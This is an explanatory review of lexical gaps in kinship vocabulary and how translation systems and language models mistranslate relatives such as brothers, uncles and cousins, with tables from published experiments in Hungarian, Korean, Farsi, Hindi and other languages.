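# Missing and mistranslated words for kinship, food, schooling and time in language models and translation systems

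## What a lexical gap is and how software mishandles it

Northern Sami, a language of northern Norway, Sweden and Finland, has three everyday words for an uncle. *Eahki* means a father's elder brother, *čeahci* a father's younger brother and *eanu* a mother's brother. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show how differently two languages can divide the same family. English speakers can make the same distinctions, but only with phrases. Such differences cause trouble for machine translation systems, multilingual dictionaries and language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). A translation can be fluent and grammatical but name the wrong relative.

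In this field, a concept is a meaning considered apart from any word for it, such as "father's elder brother". A lexicalisation is a language's word or fixed expression for a concept. For example, *eahki* is the Northern Sami lexicalisation of "father's elder brother". A language has a lexical gap when it has no lexicalisation for a concept. Two languages can each lack a term that the other has. Hindi has no word as general as English *cousin*, and English has no short equivalent for the Hindi term for a father's brother's son.

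### Where to draw the line

Researchers disagree about what counts as having a word for a concept. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, use a strict definition, under which a language has a gap unless a single word expresses the concept, even if there is a familiar phrase for it. They exclude phrases because researchers would have to judge which ones are conventional, and that is hard to do consistently across languages.

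Bentivogli, Pianta and Pianesi took a looser view when they were building an Italian counterpart to WordNet, the Princeton database of English word meanings. In *Coping with lexical gaps when building aligned multilingual wordnets* (2000), they count a fixed expression as equivalent to a word. Fixed expressions include idioms and restricted collocations, which are words that habitually go together and resist substitution, though the meaning of the whole is plain from the parts. For example, Italian speakers call an airfield a *campo d'aviazione*. They could in principle say *campo aereo*, but they don't. A gap remains only where speakers must use a free combination, a phrase built under the ordinary rules of syntax. Italian has such a gap for the English verb *to dam*, said of a river, which the dictionary gives as *sbarrare con una diga*, "block with a dam".

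Four family concepts show where the two tests come apart in English.

| Concept | English expression | Only single words count | Fixed expressions count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| elder brother | *elder brother* | gap | no gap |
| father's elder brother | *father's elder brother* | gap | gap |
| brother or sister | *sibling* | no gap | no gap |
| nephew or niece | *nibling* | unclear: the word is very rare | unclear: the word is very rare |

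*Nibling* is a problem for both tests because it is a single English word for "nephew or niece" that hardly anyone knows. Khishigsuren and colleagues adopted the looser definition but required that average speakers understand the word. This makes "nephew or niece" a gap in English and "sibling" a gap in French, where *adelphe* is a recent coinage. The condition also matters for Hungarian, where the 2022 kinship data list "brother" as a gap. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Hungarian equivalent, *fiútestvér*, but describes it as relatively rare, so the two sources are consistent only if rare words don't count.

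Both definitions produce some arbitrary results. The single-word test depends on spelling. Hungarian *nagytestvér*, "elder sibling", is written as one word and its English equivalent as two, though both join an adjective to a noun. Chinese and Thai put no spaces between words. The looser test depends on what sounds natural to speakers, and Khishigsuren and colleagues concede that even native speakers may disagree about whether *paternal uncle* or *female cousin* is an everyday expression. In *Beyond Lexical Units*, Bentivogli and Pianta later proposed a compromise in which databases would also record free phrases that recur for a concept, so that a user who meets a gap can at least find the usual way to express it.

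The looser definition seems more useful for translation. A translator who needs "elder brother" in English already has a natural phrase, so calling it a gap would flag a problem that doesn't exist. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count even fewer cases as gaps. In their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, a lexical gap occurs where even a phrase cannot give the exact meaning without a footnote. Their example is Mandarin *xiào*, which the English phrase *filial piety* only approximates. By that definition "father's elder brother" is not a gap, so a count of gaps means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

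### Gaps in languages, gaps in dictionaries, failures in output

People also use *gap* for two shortcomings unrelated to a language's vocabulary, and confusing these with lexical gaps leads to bad conclusions.

A lexical gap is normal and is not a defect in a language. English speakers understand their family relationships without a word like *eahki*, and they express the distinction in three words when it matters.

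A dictionary or database has a gap when its compilers have left out a word that exists in the language. The Collins English–Italian dictionary that Bentivogli and colleagues used gave only a long phrase for *unreliable*, although Italian has the word *inaffidabile*. They call such cases false gaps, because someone relying on that entry would record a lexical gap that Italian does not have. Khishigsuren and colleagues had the same problem with Wiktionary, the volunteer-written online dictionary. It lacked Hungarian *nagyszülő*, "grandparent", so their procedure recorded a gap in Hungarian that native speakers had to correct. Across the eight languages they checked, the Wiktionary data contained just under 60 percent of the kinship words and fixed expressions that speakers recognised.

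The problem is worse for smaller languages. The Universal Knowledge Core (UKC), a multilingual word database developed at the University of Trento, explicitly records lexical gaps and covers more than 2,100 languages. But Bella and colleagues report that only 7 percent of its word lists contain more than 1,000 words, while those for the major European languages contain more than 50,000. In a list of under 1,000 words, a missing entry is more likely to mean that nobody has filled it in than that the language has no word. Many other databases leave out language-specific words or attach them to a rough English equivalent, which hides the problem, according to Jung and colleagues.

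In an output failure, the system produces a wrong word even though the right one was in its training text. Bella and colleagues note in a footnote that translation tools had turned a younger brother into an elder one in Hungarian, Korean, Japanese and Mongolian, but that by 2024 the same tools had begun to list correct translations as second or third alternatives. The tools could produce the right words but ranked wrong ones higher, so adding the right words to a dictionary would not have helped.

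### How a system picks a word

Modern translation systems mostly work without a dictionary. They learn from parallel text, that is, from large numbers of sentences paired with their translations; one United Nations collection has about ten million sentences in six languages. Jurafsky and Martin describe the standard design. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into numbers. Another part, the decoder, produces the translation piece by piece, each piece being a word or a fragment of a word, and at every step it draws on the source sentence and on the output so far. In symbols, the system estimates

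P(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₙ),

the probability of the output pieces y given the source pieces x. Training adjusts the network so that the translations in the parallel text get as high a probability as possible. In use, the system searches for an output that scores well.

An English sentence may mention *my brother* without indicating his age, while Mandarin has *gege* for an elder brother and *didi* for a younger one. In an invented example, human translators wrote *gege* in 60 of 100 such sentences and *didi* in the other 40. Training penalises the network by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word the human wrote, so the average penalty is lowest when the network gives *gege* a probability of 0.6 and *didi* 0.4. These probabilities match the training text, but if the system then outputs the more probable word each time, it will write *gege* in all 100 sentences.

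Better search methods do not remove the effect. Most systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations, typically five to ten, and compares them as they grow, so a translation with an unpromising first word can still be chosen. This helps only if the rest of the sentence shows which word is right. Another method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, generates a batch of candidate translations and picks the one most like the rest, which if anything favours the majority again.

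When the sentence contains a clue, such as *younger than me*, the decoder can use it because it has access to every word of the source. Whether it does depends on how strongly such clues were associated with the less common word in the training text. Translation systems commonly translate each sentence separately, so they may never receive a clue from the previous sentence.

The language models in chatbots also produce text piece by piece from learned probabilities, but they usually work with more context, so they are more likely to pick up the clue. Jung and colleagues cite Ebrahimi and von der Wense (2024), who found that lexical gaps also lowered performance in multilingual question answering.

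Khishigsuren and colleagues and Bella and colleagues both explain the brother errors by word frequency. That explanation fits the way these systems work, but neither team counted the words in the training text of the systems they tested, so it is an inference, though a good one.

### Broader words, narrower words and the errors between them

Most of these errors are easier to see on a diagram. A broader term covers more cases than another, and a narrower term covers fewer. For siblings, the main concepts look like this:

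```
sibling
├── brother
│   ├── elder brother
│   └── younger brother
├── sister
│   ├── elder sister
│   └── younger sister
├── elder sibling
└── younger sibling
```

The diagram is slightly simplified, because "elder brother" strictly belongs under both "brother" and "elder sibling". The full version by Khishigsuren and colleagues has 21 sibling concepts and 33 links between them, whereas a plain tree would need only 20 links. Languages have everyday words for concepts at different levels. English has *sibling*, *brother* and *sister*. Javanese has words for "elder brother", "elder sister" and "younger sibling". Korean has a word more specific than any concept in the diagram, for an elder brother when the speaker is male.

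Moving down the diagram adds detail that is false, or at least unsupported. When *brother* becomes *gege*, a man of unstated age becomes an elder brother. Moving up loses true detail, as when *eahki* becomes *uncle*. Moving up and then down again gives the wrong neighbouring word, such as "elder brother" for "younger brother". The system may also leave the word untranslated, which happens easily because the source and target languages normally share one set of word pieces, which lets names pass through unchanged. Professional reviewers know all of these errors. In 2018 W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* published a draft list of translation errors that includes over-translation, under-translation, mistranslation and untranslated text.

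Khishigsuren and colleagues argue that translating with a broader word is less harmful than translating with a narrower one, because the broader word loses a little information while the narrower one adds something untrue. A system following their advice could translate *brother* into Hungarian as *testvér*, "sibling". Mongolian has no equivalent for either "brother" or "sibling", and a word for "relative" may sound wrong, so somebody has to work out the brother's age from the context.

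Their ranking seems right for a news report or a medical form, but it may not be right everywhere. Bella and colleagues note that in South India, a speaker who respects custom chooses among 16 words for a cousin. A vague word may seem rude there. Leaving a word untranslated can also be the best choice, as when English speakers adopted the German word *Schadenfreude*.

Researchers often score such errors by semantic distance, the number of steps between two concepts in the hierarchy. "Elder brother" and "younger brother" are two steps apart, up to "brother" and down again. The count ignores direction, so translating *brother* as *gege* scores the same single step as translating *gege* as *brother*, even though only the first adds something the writer never said.

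### Pivot languages and low-resource languages

Translation can also lose a distinction that both languages make. Many systems translate through a third language, usually English, called the pivot language. German uses *Wand* for a wall inside a building and *Mauer* for a wall outside. Both become *wall* in English, so if the target language makes the same distinction, the system has to guess which word to use.

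Developers use pivots because parallel text is scarce for pairs such as Hungarian and Swahili, and because pivots greatly reduce the number of pairs they have to cover. Google Translate supported 133 languages in early 2024. Translating directly between all of them would require covering 8,778 pairs, but pivoting through English requires only 132. Developers can also reduce the need for a pivot by training a single model on many language pairs. Databases use pivots too, and some use a language other than English, such as IndoWordNet, which covers the languages of India and uses Hindi.

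A low-resource language is one with little digital text or few tools, however many speakers it has. In February 2023, according to figures Bella and colleagues collected, Swahili had about 80 million speakers and 76,417 Wikipedia articles, while Breton had perhaps 200,000 speakers and 78,361 articles. Most of the world's languages have no large body of parallel text, and in a small collection a rare word may appear only a few times or never.

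A shortage of text cannot fully explain the brother error, however, because it also appeared in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of text. Bella and colleagues therefore distinguish data shortages from design limits that more text cannot fix. A database that includes only the meanings of English words has no place for *eahki*, however many Sami words its compilers add. They use the term language modelling bias for a technology's uneven handling of different languages, and they aim it mainly at design limits of this kind.

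### Why family, food, school and time

Families, food, schools and calendars come up often in discussions of lexical gaps because they differ from one society to the next and translators can hardly avoid the everyday words for them. The evidence is much better for some of these subjects than for others.

Lexical gaps are far better documented for kinship than for food, schooling or time. Most kinship terms can be defined by a few attributes, chiefly sex, relative age and the chain of parents, children and siblings that links two people, so researchers can list the possible concepts in advance and check each language against the list. Anthropologists had also done much of the groundwork. George Murdock's 1970 survey supplied patterns for 566 languages, and Khishigsuren and colleagues built on it to record 37,370 gaps across 198 concepts and 699 languages. Their paper also names the domains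 in which linguists have mostly compared vocabularies, which include kinship, body parts, colour, motion and pain but not food, schooling or time.

Some food terms are well described, especially words for rice, but there is nothing on the scale of the kinship data. Less has been written about education. Bella and colleagues name school systems as an area where English-centred databases distort other languages, but give no example there. Work on clock times and calendars is also sparse. An error rate for words meaning "brother" is therefore weak evidence of how often the same system gets a school certificate or an hour of the day wrong.

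## Brothers, uncles and cousins in machine translation

On 20 December 2021, Khishigsuren and colleagues used Google Translate to put the sentence *My brother is three years younger than me* into five languages. The Russian translation was correct. The Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian translations were grammatical but absurd, because in each the speaker's elder brother was three years younger.

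| Language | Word in the translation | Meaning | Word that would have fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | *brat* | brother | *brat* |
| Hungarian | *bátyám* | my elder brother | *öcsém* |
| Japanese | *ani* | elder brother | *otōto* |
| Korean | *hyeong* | elder brother of a male speaker | *namdongsaeng* |
| Mongolian | *akh* | elder brother | *eregtei düü* |

Russian *brat* covers the same people as English *brother*. The other four languages have no everyday word for "brother", so the system had to choose between narrower words.

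The words *younger than me* show that the sentence is about a younger brother. The system translated those words correctly but still chose the word for an older brother. Its Mongolian sentence ends in *düü*, which means "younger" there and is also half of the phrase for a younger brother.

The Korean translation adds a second unsupported detail, that the speaker is male. *Hyeong* is a man's word for his elder brother, and a woman would say *oppa*. Men and women both use *namdongsaeng* for a younger brother, so that word would have avoided both mistakes.

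The broader word *testvér*, "sibling", would have fixed the Hungarian sentence, though it leaves out that the sibling is male. Mongolian has no everyday word for "sibling", and "my relative is three years younger than me" sounds odd, so a Mongolian translator has to use the clue about age to choose a narrower word. Without such a clue, the translator must guess, ask or rephrase.

### Sisters, cousins and parents

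The mistake can also make people younger. Khalilia, Bella and colleagues (2023), in *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects*, used Google Translate to put *My sister is ten years older than me* into Javanese and got a sentence meaning "my younger sibling is ten years older than me". They explain that Javanese has no word for "sister" or "younger sister", so the system used *adhi*, "younger sibling". But Javanese does have *mbakyu*, "elder sister", which fits the sentence, and *sedulur*, "sibling", which would have been a safe fallback. The lack of a word for "sister" explains why the system needed a substitute, but not why it used *adhi*. Frequency might account for this if *adhi* is by far the most common of these words in Javanese text, but Khalilia and colleagues give no counts.

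In their Arabic example, Google Translate turned *his cousin gave birth to a twin* into a sentence in which his father's brother's son gave birth. Arabic has no general word for "cousin", and its usual terms specify the cousin's sex and whether the cousin is the child of a paternal or maternal aunt or uncle. The error about sex was avoidable, because *gave birth* indicates that the cousin is female. But the English didn't show which side of the family the cousin was on, so any of the usual Arabic terms would have added something the writer never mentioned.

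A similar failure can happen even when the target language has a suitable word, as in Spanish. Li, Hauer and colleagues (2024), in *Translation-based Lexicalization Generation and Lexical Gap Detection*, report that Google Translate rendered *Robin is my parent but not my father* as *Robin es mi padre pero no mi padre*. *Padre* normally means "father", but it can also mean "parent", especially in the plural. Either use is acceptable alone, but using both here makes the sentence contradict itself. *Progenitor*, a less common word for a parent, would have avoided the contradiction.

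All of these are single sentences that researchers published because they failed. They show what kinds of error occurred, but not how often.

### Fifty sentences in five languages

Khishigsuren and colleagues also ran a larger test. They adapted 50 sentences from the British National Corpus, a collection of British English texts and speech, to include kinship terms from six groups: siblings, grandparents, grandchildren, uncles and aunts, nephews and nieces, and cousins. They labelled each term with its meaning, translated the sentences into the same five languages with Google Translate, and automatically identified the meaning of each translated term. They then measured the semantic distance between each term's original and translated meanings, using the hierarchy of concepts from their 699-language kinship database.

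A perfect translation scores 0. In the researchers' worked example, using Mongolian *akh* ("elder brother") for "younger brother" scores 2, for one step up to "brother" and one down. The same mistake scores 3 in Korean, because *hyeong* also specifies the speaker's sex and so sits one level below "elder brother". The path goes up to "elder brother", up again to "brother" and down to "younger brother". This may be part of the reason Korean has the worst average for sentences containing a gap.

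| English into | Gaps | Average distance, sentences with gaps | Average distance, all sentences | Average distance, other sentences (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Japanese | 13 | 1.06 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Korean | 12 | 1.58 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Hungarian | 19 | 1.31 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Mongolian | 12 | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is calculated from the others, assuming each gap belongs to a different sentence. For Mongolian, the calculation is (50 × 1.12 − 12 × 1.33) / 38, or about 1.05.

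Sentences with gaps did worse in every language, and Khishigsuren and colleagues conclude that gaps are a weak point of machine translation. They also suggest that Russian did best because it had the fewest gaps, but this is hard to reconcile with the table. Japanese had 13 gaps, more than Korean or Mongolian, yet its overall average is nearly as good as Russian's. Mongolian had 12 gaps and the worst average. On the calculated figures, about 70 percent of the total Mongolian distance came from sentences with no gap, where Mongolian had a suitable term. Some of that distance could come from ordinary bad translation, and some from the automatic step that assigned meanings to the translated words.

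The scoring also has a weakness. Khishigsuren and colleagues use "younger brother" as the correct meaning in their worked example, presumably because the sentence makes the age clear. They don't say whether they labelled every sentence by its context or sometimes used the plain meaning of the English word. The choice affects the scores, as the possible Hungarian translations of *brother* show.

| Hungarian word | Meaning | Steps from "younger brother" | Steps from "brother" |
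|---|---|---|---|
| *öcs* | younger brother | 0 | 1 |
| *testvér* | sibling | 2 | 1 |
| *báty* | elder brother | 2 | 1 |

If the label is "brother", all three words score 1, including the correct one. With such labels a gap sentence can hardly score below 1, because the target language has no everyday word for exactly the labelled meaning. The Russian average of 1.00 and the Japanese average of 1.06 are suspiciously close to that minimum. If the label is "younger brother", the correct word scores 0, but the vague and truthful *testvér* scores the same as the absurd *báty*. Either way, the measure gives no credit for the broader word that Khishigsuren and colleagues themselves recommend.

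The experiment is decent evidence that Google Translate often got kinship terms wrong in Korean, Hungarian and Mongolian in 2021, but much weaker evidence of how much lexical gaps contributed to those errors. Bella and colleagues later turned the all-sentence averages into a single bias score, which has the same problems.

### When two uncles become one

Translation into English causes the opposite problem, because the English word is often broader. In Farsi, an *amoo* is a father's brother and a *daei* is a mother's brother. Both normally become *uncle*, and the lost distinction usually doesn't matter. In *Zero-Shot vs. Translation-Based Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Ebrahimi and von der Wense (2024) built a test in which it does.

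Each item has two short statements, a question and three possible answers, one of which is "not answerable". For example, the statements might give the *amoo*'s name as Sena and the *daei*'s name as Ali, and the question might ask for the *amoo*'s name. The answer is Sena. If a translator writes *uncle* throughout, the text has two uncles with different names, and the question becomes unanswerable because nobody can tell which uncle it is about.

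Translation can also make an unanswerable question look answerable. Suppose the text gives the *amoo*'s name, Sena, and the *daei*'s favourite food, and the question asks for the *daei*'s name. The right answer is "not answerable", because the text doesn't give that name. But if the translation uses *uncle* for both, Sena looks like the answer.

Ebrahimi and von der Wense generated such items from templates in Farsi, Hindi, Vietnamese, German and Catalan, and drew three samples of 3,000 items for each language. They tested several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on four versions of each item: the original, an exact English version with terms such as *paternal uncle*, and English translations by Google Translate and by Meta's translation model NLLB. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 chose the right answer when the question was answerable and the same English word would describe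 both relatives.

| Language | Exact English | Original language | NLLB translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi | 98.7% | 78.8% | 66.6% | 39.4% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 90.8% | 54.3% | 38.0% |
| Vietnamese | 99.9% | 83.3% | 19.9% | 29.8% |
| German | 99.9% | 98.6% | 22.4% | 26.2% |
| Catalan | 99.5% | 98.7% | 25.0% | 23.4% |

Random guessing would get a third of these questions right. Several of the scores are below that, even though GPT-3.5 gets nearly everything right when the English is exact. If the translation has merged the two relatives, "not answerable" is the sensible reply, but the test counts it as wrong, so a very low score probably means that GPT-3.5 read a bad translation correctly.

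Most of the fall came from merging the relatives rather than from generally poor translation. Ebrahimi and von der Wense included items in which the two relatives have different English names, such as an uncle and an aunt. On the answerable items of this kind, Google's Farsi translations lowered the score from 97.3 to 81.4 percent, a loss of 16 points. The loss was 59 points on items in which the relatives share an English name, such as two uncles.

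The German and Catalan results are surprising because the two languages have almost the same family vocabulary as English. In the researchers' list of terms, the only distinction they make that English lacks is between male and female cousins (*Cousin* and *Cousine* in German, *cosí* and *cosina* in Catalan), so the conflicting items must have come from there. That distinction was enough to bring GPT-3.5 down from nearly perfect to about one correct answer in four.

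When the question was unanswerable in Farsi, GPT-3.5 got 85.0 percent right with exact English, 50.7 percent with NLLB's translations and 33.8 percent with Google Translate's. NLLB's higher score than Google Translate's doesn't prove that its translations were more accurate. Ebrahimi and von der Wense point out that a wrong translation can sometimes help here, because an error that makes the two relatives look less alike also makes it easier to see that the question has no answer.

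GPT-3.5 scored only 48.3 percent on the unanswerable questions when it read the Farsi directly, so avoiding translation did not solve the problem. The exact English version also had an advantage, because the researchers wrote the templates in English first and the models generally handled English best. The comparison still shows that an English text could carry all the information needed, but the translation systems of the time left some of it out.

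### Human translators dropped the distinction too

Ebrahimi and von der Wense tested whether competent people would succeed where the systems failed. They asked 11 people fluent in Farsi and English, many with professional translation experience, to each translate 15 short passages into English. The only guideline was to preserve the meaning, and nobody told the participants about the questions that would follow.

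Five participants first saw single sentences, in which plain *uncle* or *aunt* is natural, and then passages with two conflicting relatives. Two of them used specific terms such as *paternal uncle* for the conflicting passages, though one did so only in the second half. The other three kept writing *uncle* for both men. Of the six participants who saw the conflicting passages first, five used specific terms.

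Ebrahimi and von der Wense suggest that people who begin with the general word tend to stick with it. That is plausible, but with only 11 volunteers, all acquaintances of the researchers, the difference between two in five and five in six could easily be chance. The study does show that four of the 11 merged the relatives even though their passage mentioned both.

Translation systems learn from human translations. If people regularly write *uncle* for both *amoo* and *daei*, a system trained on their work will learn to do the same, and more text of that kind won't help much. Whether *uncle* is an error depends on the context. *My uncle is visiting on Friday* is a good translation of a Farsi sentence about an *amoo*, but a bad one if the next sentence mentions a *daei* or the reader is a lawyer sorting out an inheritance.

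In February 2024, Li and colleagues gave Google Translate a Spanish sentence meaning "I have a female cousin but no male cousin", with *prima* for the woman and *primo* for the man. The result was *I have a cousin but I have no cousin*. A similar Chinese sentence, about an elder male and an elder female cousin on the father's side, produced nearly the same contradiction. A human translator would be unlikely to leave this uncorrected, because the contrast between the cousins is the point of the sentence.

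Readers may also want more detail than translators usually supply. In *Translating the Untranslatable*, Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use Chinese *shūshu*, a father's younger brother, as an example of a word that English can match only with a less specific one. They asked bilingual readers to rank seven English translations of each hard-to-translate Spanish or Japanese sentence. Overall, the readers liked translations with an added explanation best. When the languages differed in how specific a word was, they most liked translations that offered several options, such as *he/she went home* for a Spanish sentence that doesn't give the person's sex.

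For kinship, an explanation might read *my uncle (my father's younger brother)*, and a list of options might give the Japanese words for both older and younger brother when an English writer mentions a brother of unknown age. However, the study didn't test Chinese, and OpenAI's GPT-4o generated both the sentences and the translations, so the study is only indirect evidence about uncles. Readers also liked explanations more when they imagined a textbook and less when they imagined a film, where subtitles have no room for them.

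### Teaching a system the difference

Ebrahimi and von der Wense then tried to train NLLB to make the distinction. They added sentence pairs in which the English used specific terms wherever two relatives would otherwise share one, and they left some kinship terms out of the training data to see whether the model would learn a general rule.

NLLB mostly learned individual words, such as the one for a paternal uncle, and did not learn to be specific whenever two relatives might be confused. For Farsi passages with two relatives, accuracy on terms in the training material rose from 56 percent to 98 percent after 500 training steps. Accuracy on terms kept out of the training material rose from 7 percent to 19 percent after 100 steps, then fell to zero by 1,000 steps. In Vietnamese, accuracy on the unfamiliar terms rose from 52 to 74 percent, but it too fell below 10 percent with longer training.

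GPT-3.5 was also tested as a translator, with one worked example in the prompt to show the kind of detail wanted. It got both relatives right in only 12 percent of passages and at least one right in 40 percent, though it had the general word right in 79 percent of cases. It often copied the specific terms from the example whether or not they applied, so a translation of a passage about two uncles could include the aunts from the prompt. GPT-3.5 evidently imitated the example's specificity, which is worse than being vague when the specific term is wrong, since *uncle* at least isn't false.

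These experiments used small amounts of artificial text and models that are several generations old. They give reason to doubt that a few extra examples would have fixed the problem in 2024, but they can't show what a stronger model would do with the same instructions.

### Losing a cousin's sex on the way through English

When English is the pivot between two other languages, both kinds of error can happen in one translation. Bella and colleagues give the example of a French sentence meaning "my cousin married a tall man", in which the cousin is a woman (*cousine*). Italian has an exact equivalent, *cugina*, but English has a lexical gap because *cousin* doesn't specify gender. The system therefore had to choose between *cugina* and the masculine *cugino* when translating from English into Italian, and it made the cousin a man.

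Users see only the French and the Italian, so the English step between them is normally hidden. Li and colleagues showed its effect by translating a Spanish sentence into English and back. In April 2024, Google Translate turned *amo a mi prima*, "I love my female cousin", into *I love my cousin*, and then turned that into *amo a mi primo*, with a male cousin. The English was a good translation, and the error arose only when it was used as the source for the next one.

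Grammatical gender gets lost in the same way, and researchers have studied it more closely than kinship. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a Bulgarian sentence in which a woman says she is happy. Google Translate rendered it in French as *je suis heureux*, the masculine form. The proposed explanation is that the system translated through English, where *I am happy* doesn't show the speaker's gender.

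That explanation is likely but hard to confirm without access to the system. A system that translates directly can also produce too many masculine forms if they are more common in its training text. And Google Translate did not always go through English. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (2016) reports a case in which the translation kept the gender of *ellas*, the Spanish word for "they" when the people are all female, which would have been lost in the English *they*.

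Removing the pivot helps, but not always. *Gender Lost In Translation* (2023) compares translation through a pivot with direct translation by a single multilingual model, between languages that were never paired in its training data. It measures how evenly the systems handle masculine and feminine forms. For sentences about someone else, such as *my dad felt alienated*, direct translation was more even than a pivot through English, German or Spanish. For sentences about the speaker, such as *I felt alienated*, direct translation was only slightly more even than the English pivot, and it was less even than the German and Spanish ones.

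The choice of pivot matters as well as the decision to use one. Spanish would be a better pivot than English for translating the French *cousine* into Italian, because *cousine* could become *prima* and then *cugina*, which keeps the cousin female. It would not help in translating the Farsi *amoo* into Hindi, because the ordinary Spanish word *tío*, like the English *uncle*, covers uncles on both sides. Hardly any language makes every distinction found in other languages, so a pivot that preserves one family relationship may well lose another.

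Another remedy is to keep the original text available at the final step. *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023) describes a small trial in which an early OpenAI model received both the source passage and an English translation of it. In one passage the verbs showed the speaker's sex, which English verbs don't do, and the model got all of them right. But the English step brought no clear improvement overall, so the main experiments omitted it. A language model that can translate words such as *cousine* directly doesn't need the English step.

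### What is known about newer systems

The tests described so far mostly date from 2021 to 2024, so their scores are not a reliable guide to translation in late 2026. By 2024, Bella and colleagues had already noticed correct translations of the *brother* sentence among the alternatives.

Newer language models seem to be better at related problems. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested translations of sentences from novels that contain culture-specific words and expressions, in 12 combinations of languages. The best language models beat established services such as Google Translate. On a seven-point scale, Grok-4.1 averaged 5.18 and GPT-4 averaged 5.14, while a larger version of NLLB than the one in the Farsi experiment averaged 3.10. Larger models tended to do better, and letting models reason before answering helped, particularly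 with preserving the original meaning.

That last result is encouraging for sentences like the one about the younger brother, where the clue is available to the system. But Yuan and colleagues didn't score kinship terms separately, and they used another language model for grading. The sentences also came from famous books such as *Don Quixote* and *The Great Gatsby*, so the models may have seen published translations of them during training.

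No one seems to have published a rerun of the 50 sentences or the Farsi questions on current translators. Jung and colleagues' May 2026 review of the evidence on lexical gaps and translation still relied on the experiments from 2022 and 2024. The *brother* sentence may well come out right almost everywhere by now, and checking would take a few minutes. But a few correct sentences wouldn't show much about how translators handle cousins in Javanese or passages in which the clue is two pages back.

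Recent research on kinship has turned to the words language models produce when writing in other languages. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, tested this in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) reports an Urdu story in which a model used the word for a paternal grandmother to refer to a maternal one.

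## Kinship words written by language models

A translation system starts from a word that someone has already written, but a chatbot writing a birthday greeting in Hindi has to choose the word for the relative. Researchers test language models on kinship terms in three main ways: the model chooses a term from a short list, uses one in its own text, or works out from facts about a family how two people are related. A model can do well at one task and badly at another, so a score means little unless the reader knows which task it came from.

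### Greetings in Hindi, Tamil and Korean

Pardasani and Singh mainly tested the kinship words that models write. In September 2026 they reported on 4,500 responses from five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The prompts asked for a birthday greeting or a wedding invitation to one of 25 relatives, including grandparents, uncles, aunts, siblings' children and in-laws. If a prompt asks for a Hindi greeting to "my father's elder brother", the message should contain *tau* or the politer *tauji*. *Chacha* would be wrong, because it means a father's younger brother.

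Nearly half of the responses came from prompts that named only a broad category, such as an uncle or an aunt. Several words could be right for these prompts, but the scoring accepted only one, so the main results cover only the 2,310 responses to prompts that specified the exact relation. The table shows how often each model produced an accepted word. The figures for single languages are calculated from the paper's counts of failures.

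| Model | All | Hindi | Korean | Tamil | Replies without the requested script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 72.3% | 72.7% | 77.2% | 66.7% | 0 of 462 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.7% | 54.7% | 48.8% | 42.7% | 84 of 462 |
| Sarvam-M | 40.5% | 45.3% | 30.2% | 46.7% | 8 of 462 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35.1% | 31.3% | 42.0% | 31.3% | 0 of 462 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.2% | 39.3% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 162 of 462 |

Each prompt stated the relation in English, so the models did not need to reason about families, but four of the five still produced an accepted word less than half the time. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is clearly ahead at 72.29 percent. The order of the others is less certain because the margins of error of neighbouring models overlap. Overall accuracy was almost the same for birthday messages (44.07 percent) and wedding messages (44.24 percent).

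Llama-3.3-70B, from Meta, came last with 24.24 percent because of Korean. None of its 162 Korean replies contained any Hangul, the Korean alphabet. Most mixed romanised Korean with English explanations. In Hindi and Tamil it wrote the native scripts normally and did slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Its score of zero in Korean is therefore good evidence of a problem with writing Korean, but a poor measure of its Korean vocabulary. Kimi-K2.6 had similar trouble on a smaller scale, and 47 of its 68 Hindi failures contained no Hindi script.

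Words for in-laws were among the hardest. Accuracy was 4 percent for a husband's sister's husband and 7 percent for a younger sister's husband, though it reached 58 percent for an elder brother's wife. Some of these failures may reflect politeness, because people don't always address a relative with the word they use when talking about them. Hindi *sala*, the expected word for a wife's brother, is also a common insult, so a tactful writer might avoid it in a birthday card.

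### Why choosing a word is easier

Pardasani and Singh also gave two of the models a four-option question about each fully specified relation. GPT-OSS-120B chose the right word in 90.67 percent of the 75 cases where it gave a usable answer, but produced an accepted word in only 36.00 percent of its greetings for the same cases. Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in 77.92 percent of cases and produced an accepted word in 24.24 percent.

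The researchers warn against concluding that the models knew the words and failed to use them, and their own sample questions show why. One asks for the Tamil word for a father's younger brother and offers *periyamma*, *naathanar*, *chithappa* and *anni*. Only *chithappa* refers to a man, so a model could answer correctly without knowing anything else about the word. GPT-OSS-120B still chose *naathanar*, a husband's sister. The wrong options came from the general list of kinship terms and were not chosen to be close to the right answer. A harder question would have included *periyappa*, a father's elder brother.

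Choosing also requires no spelling, because the model answers with a single Latin letter. This explains the whole gap in Korean for Llama-3.3-70B, which chose correctly all 27 times but scored zero in its greetings. Excluding Korean, it chose correctly 66 percent of the time and produced an accepted word 37 percent of the time, so the gap shrinks from 54 points to 29. But script cannot explain the 55-point gap for GPT-OSS-120B, since its replies always contained the right script.

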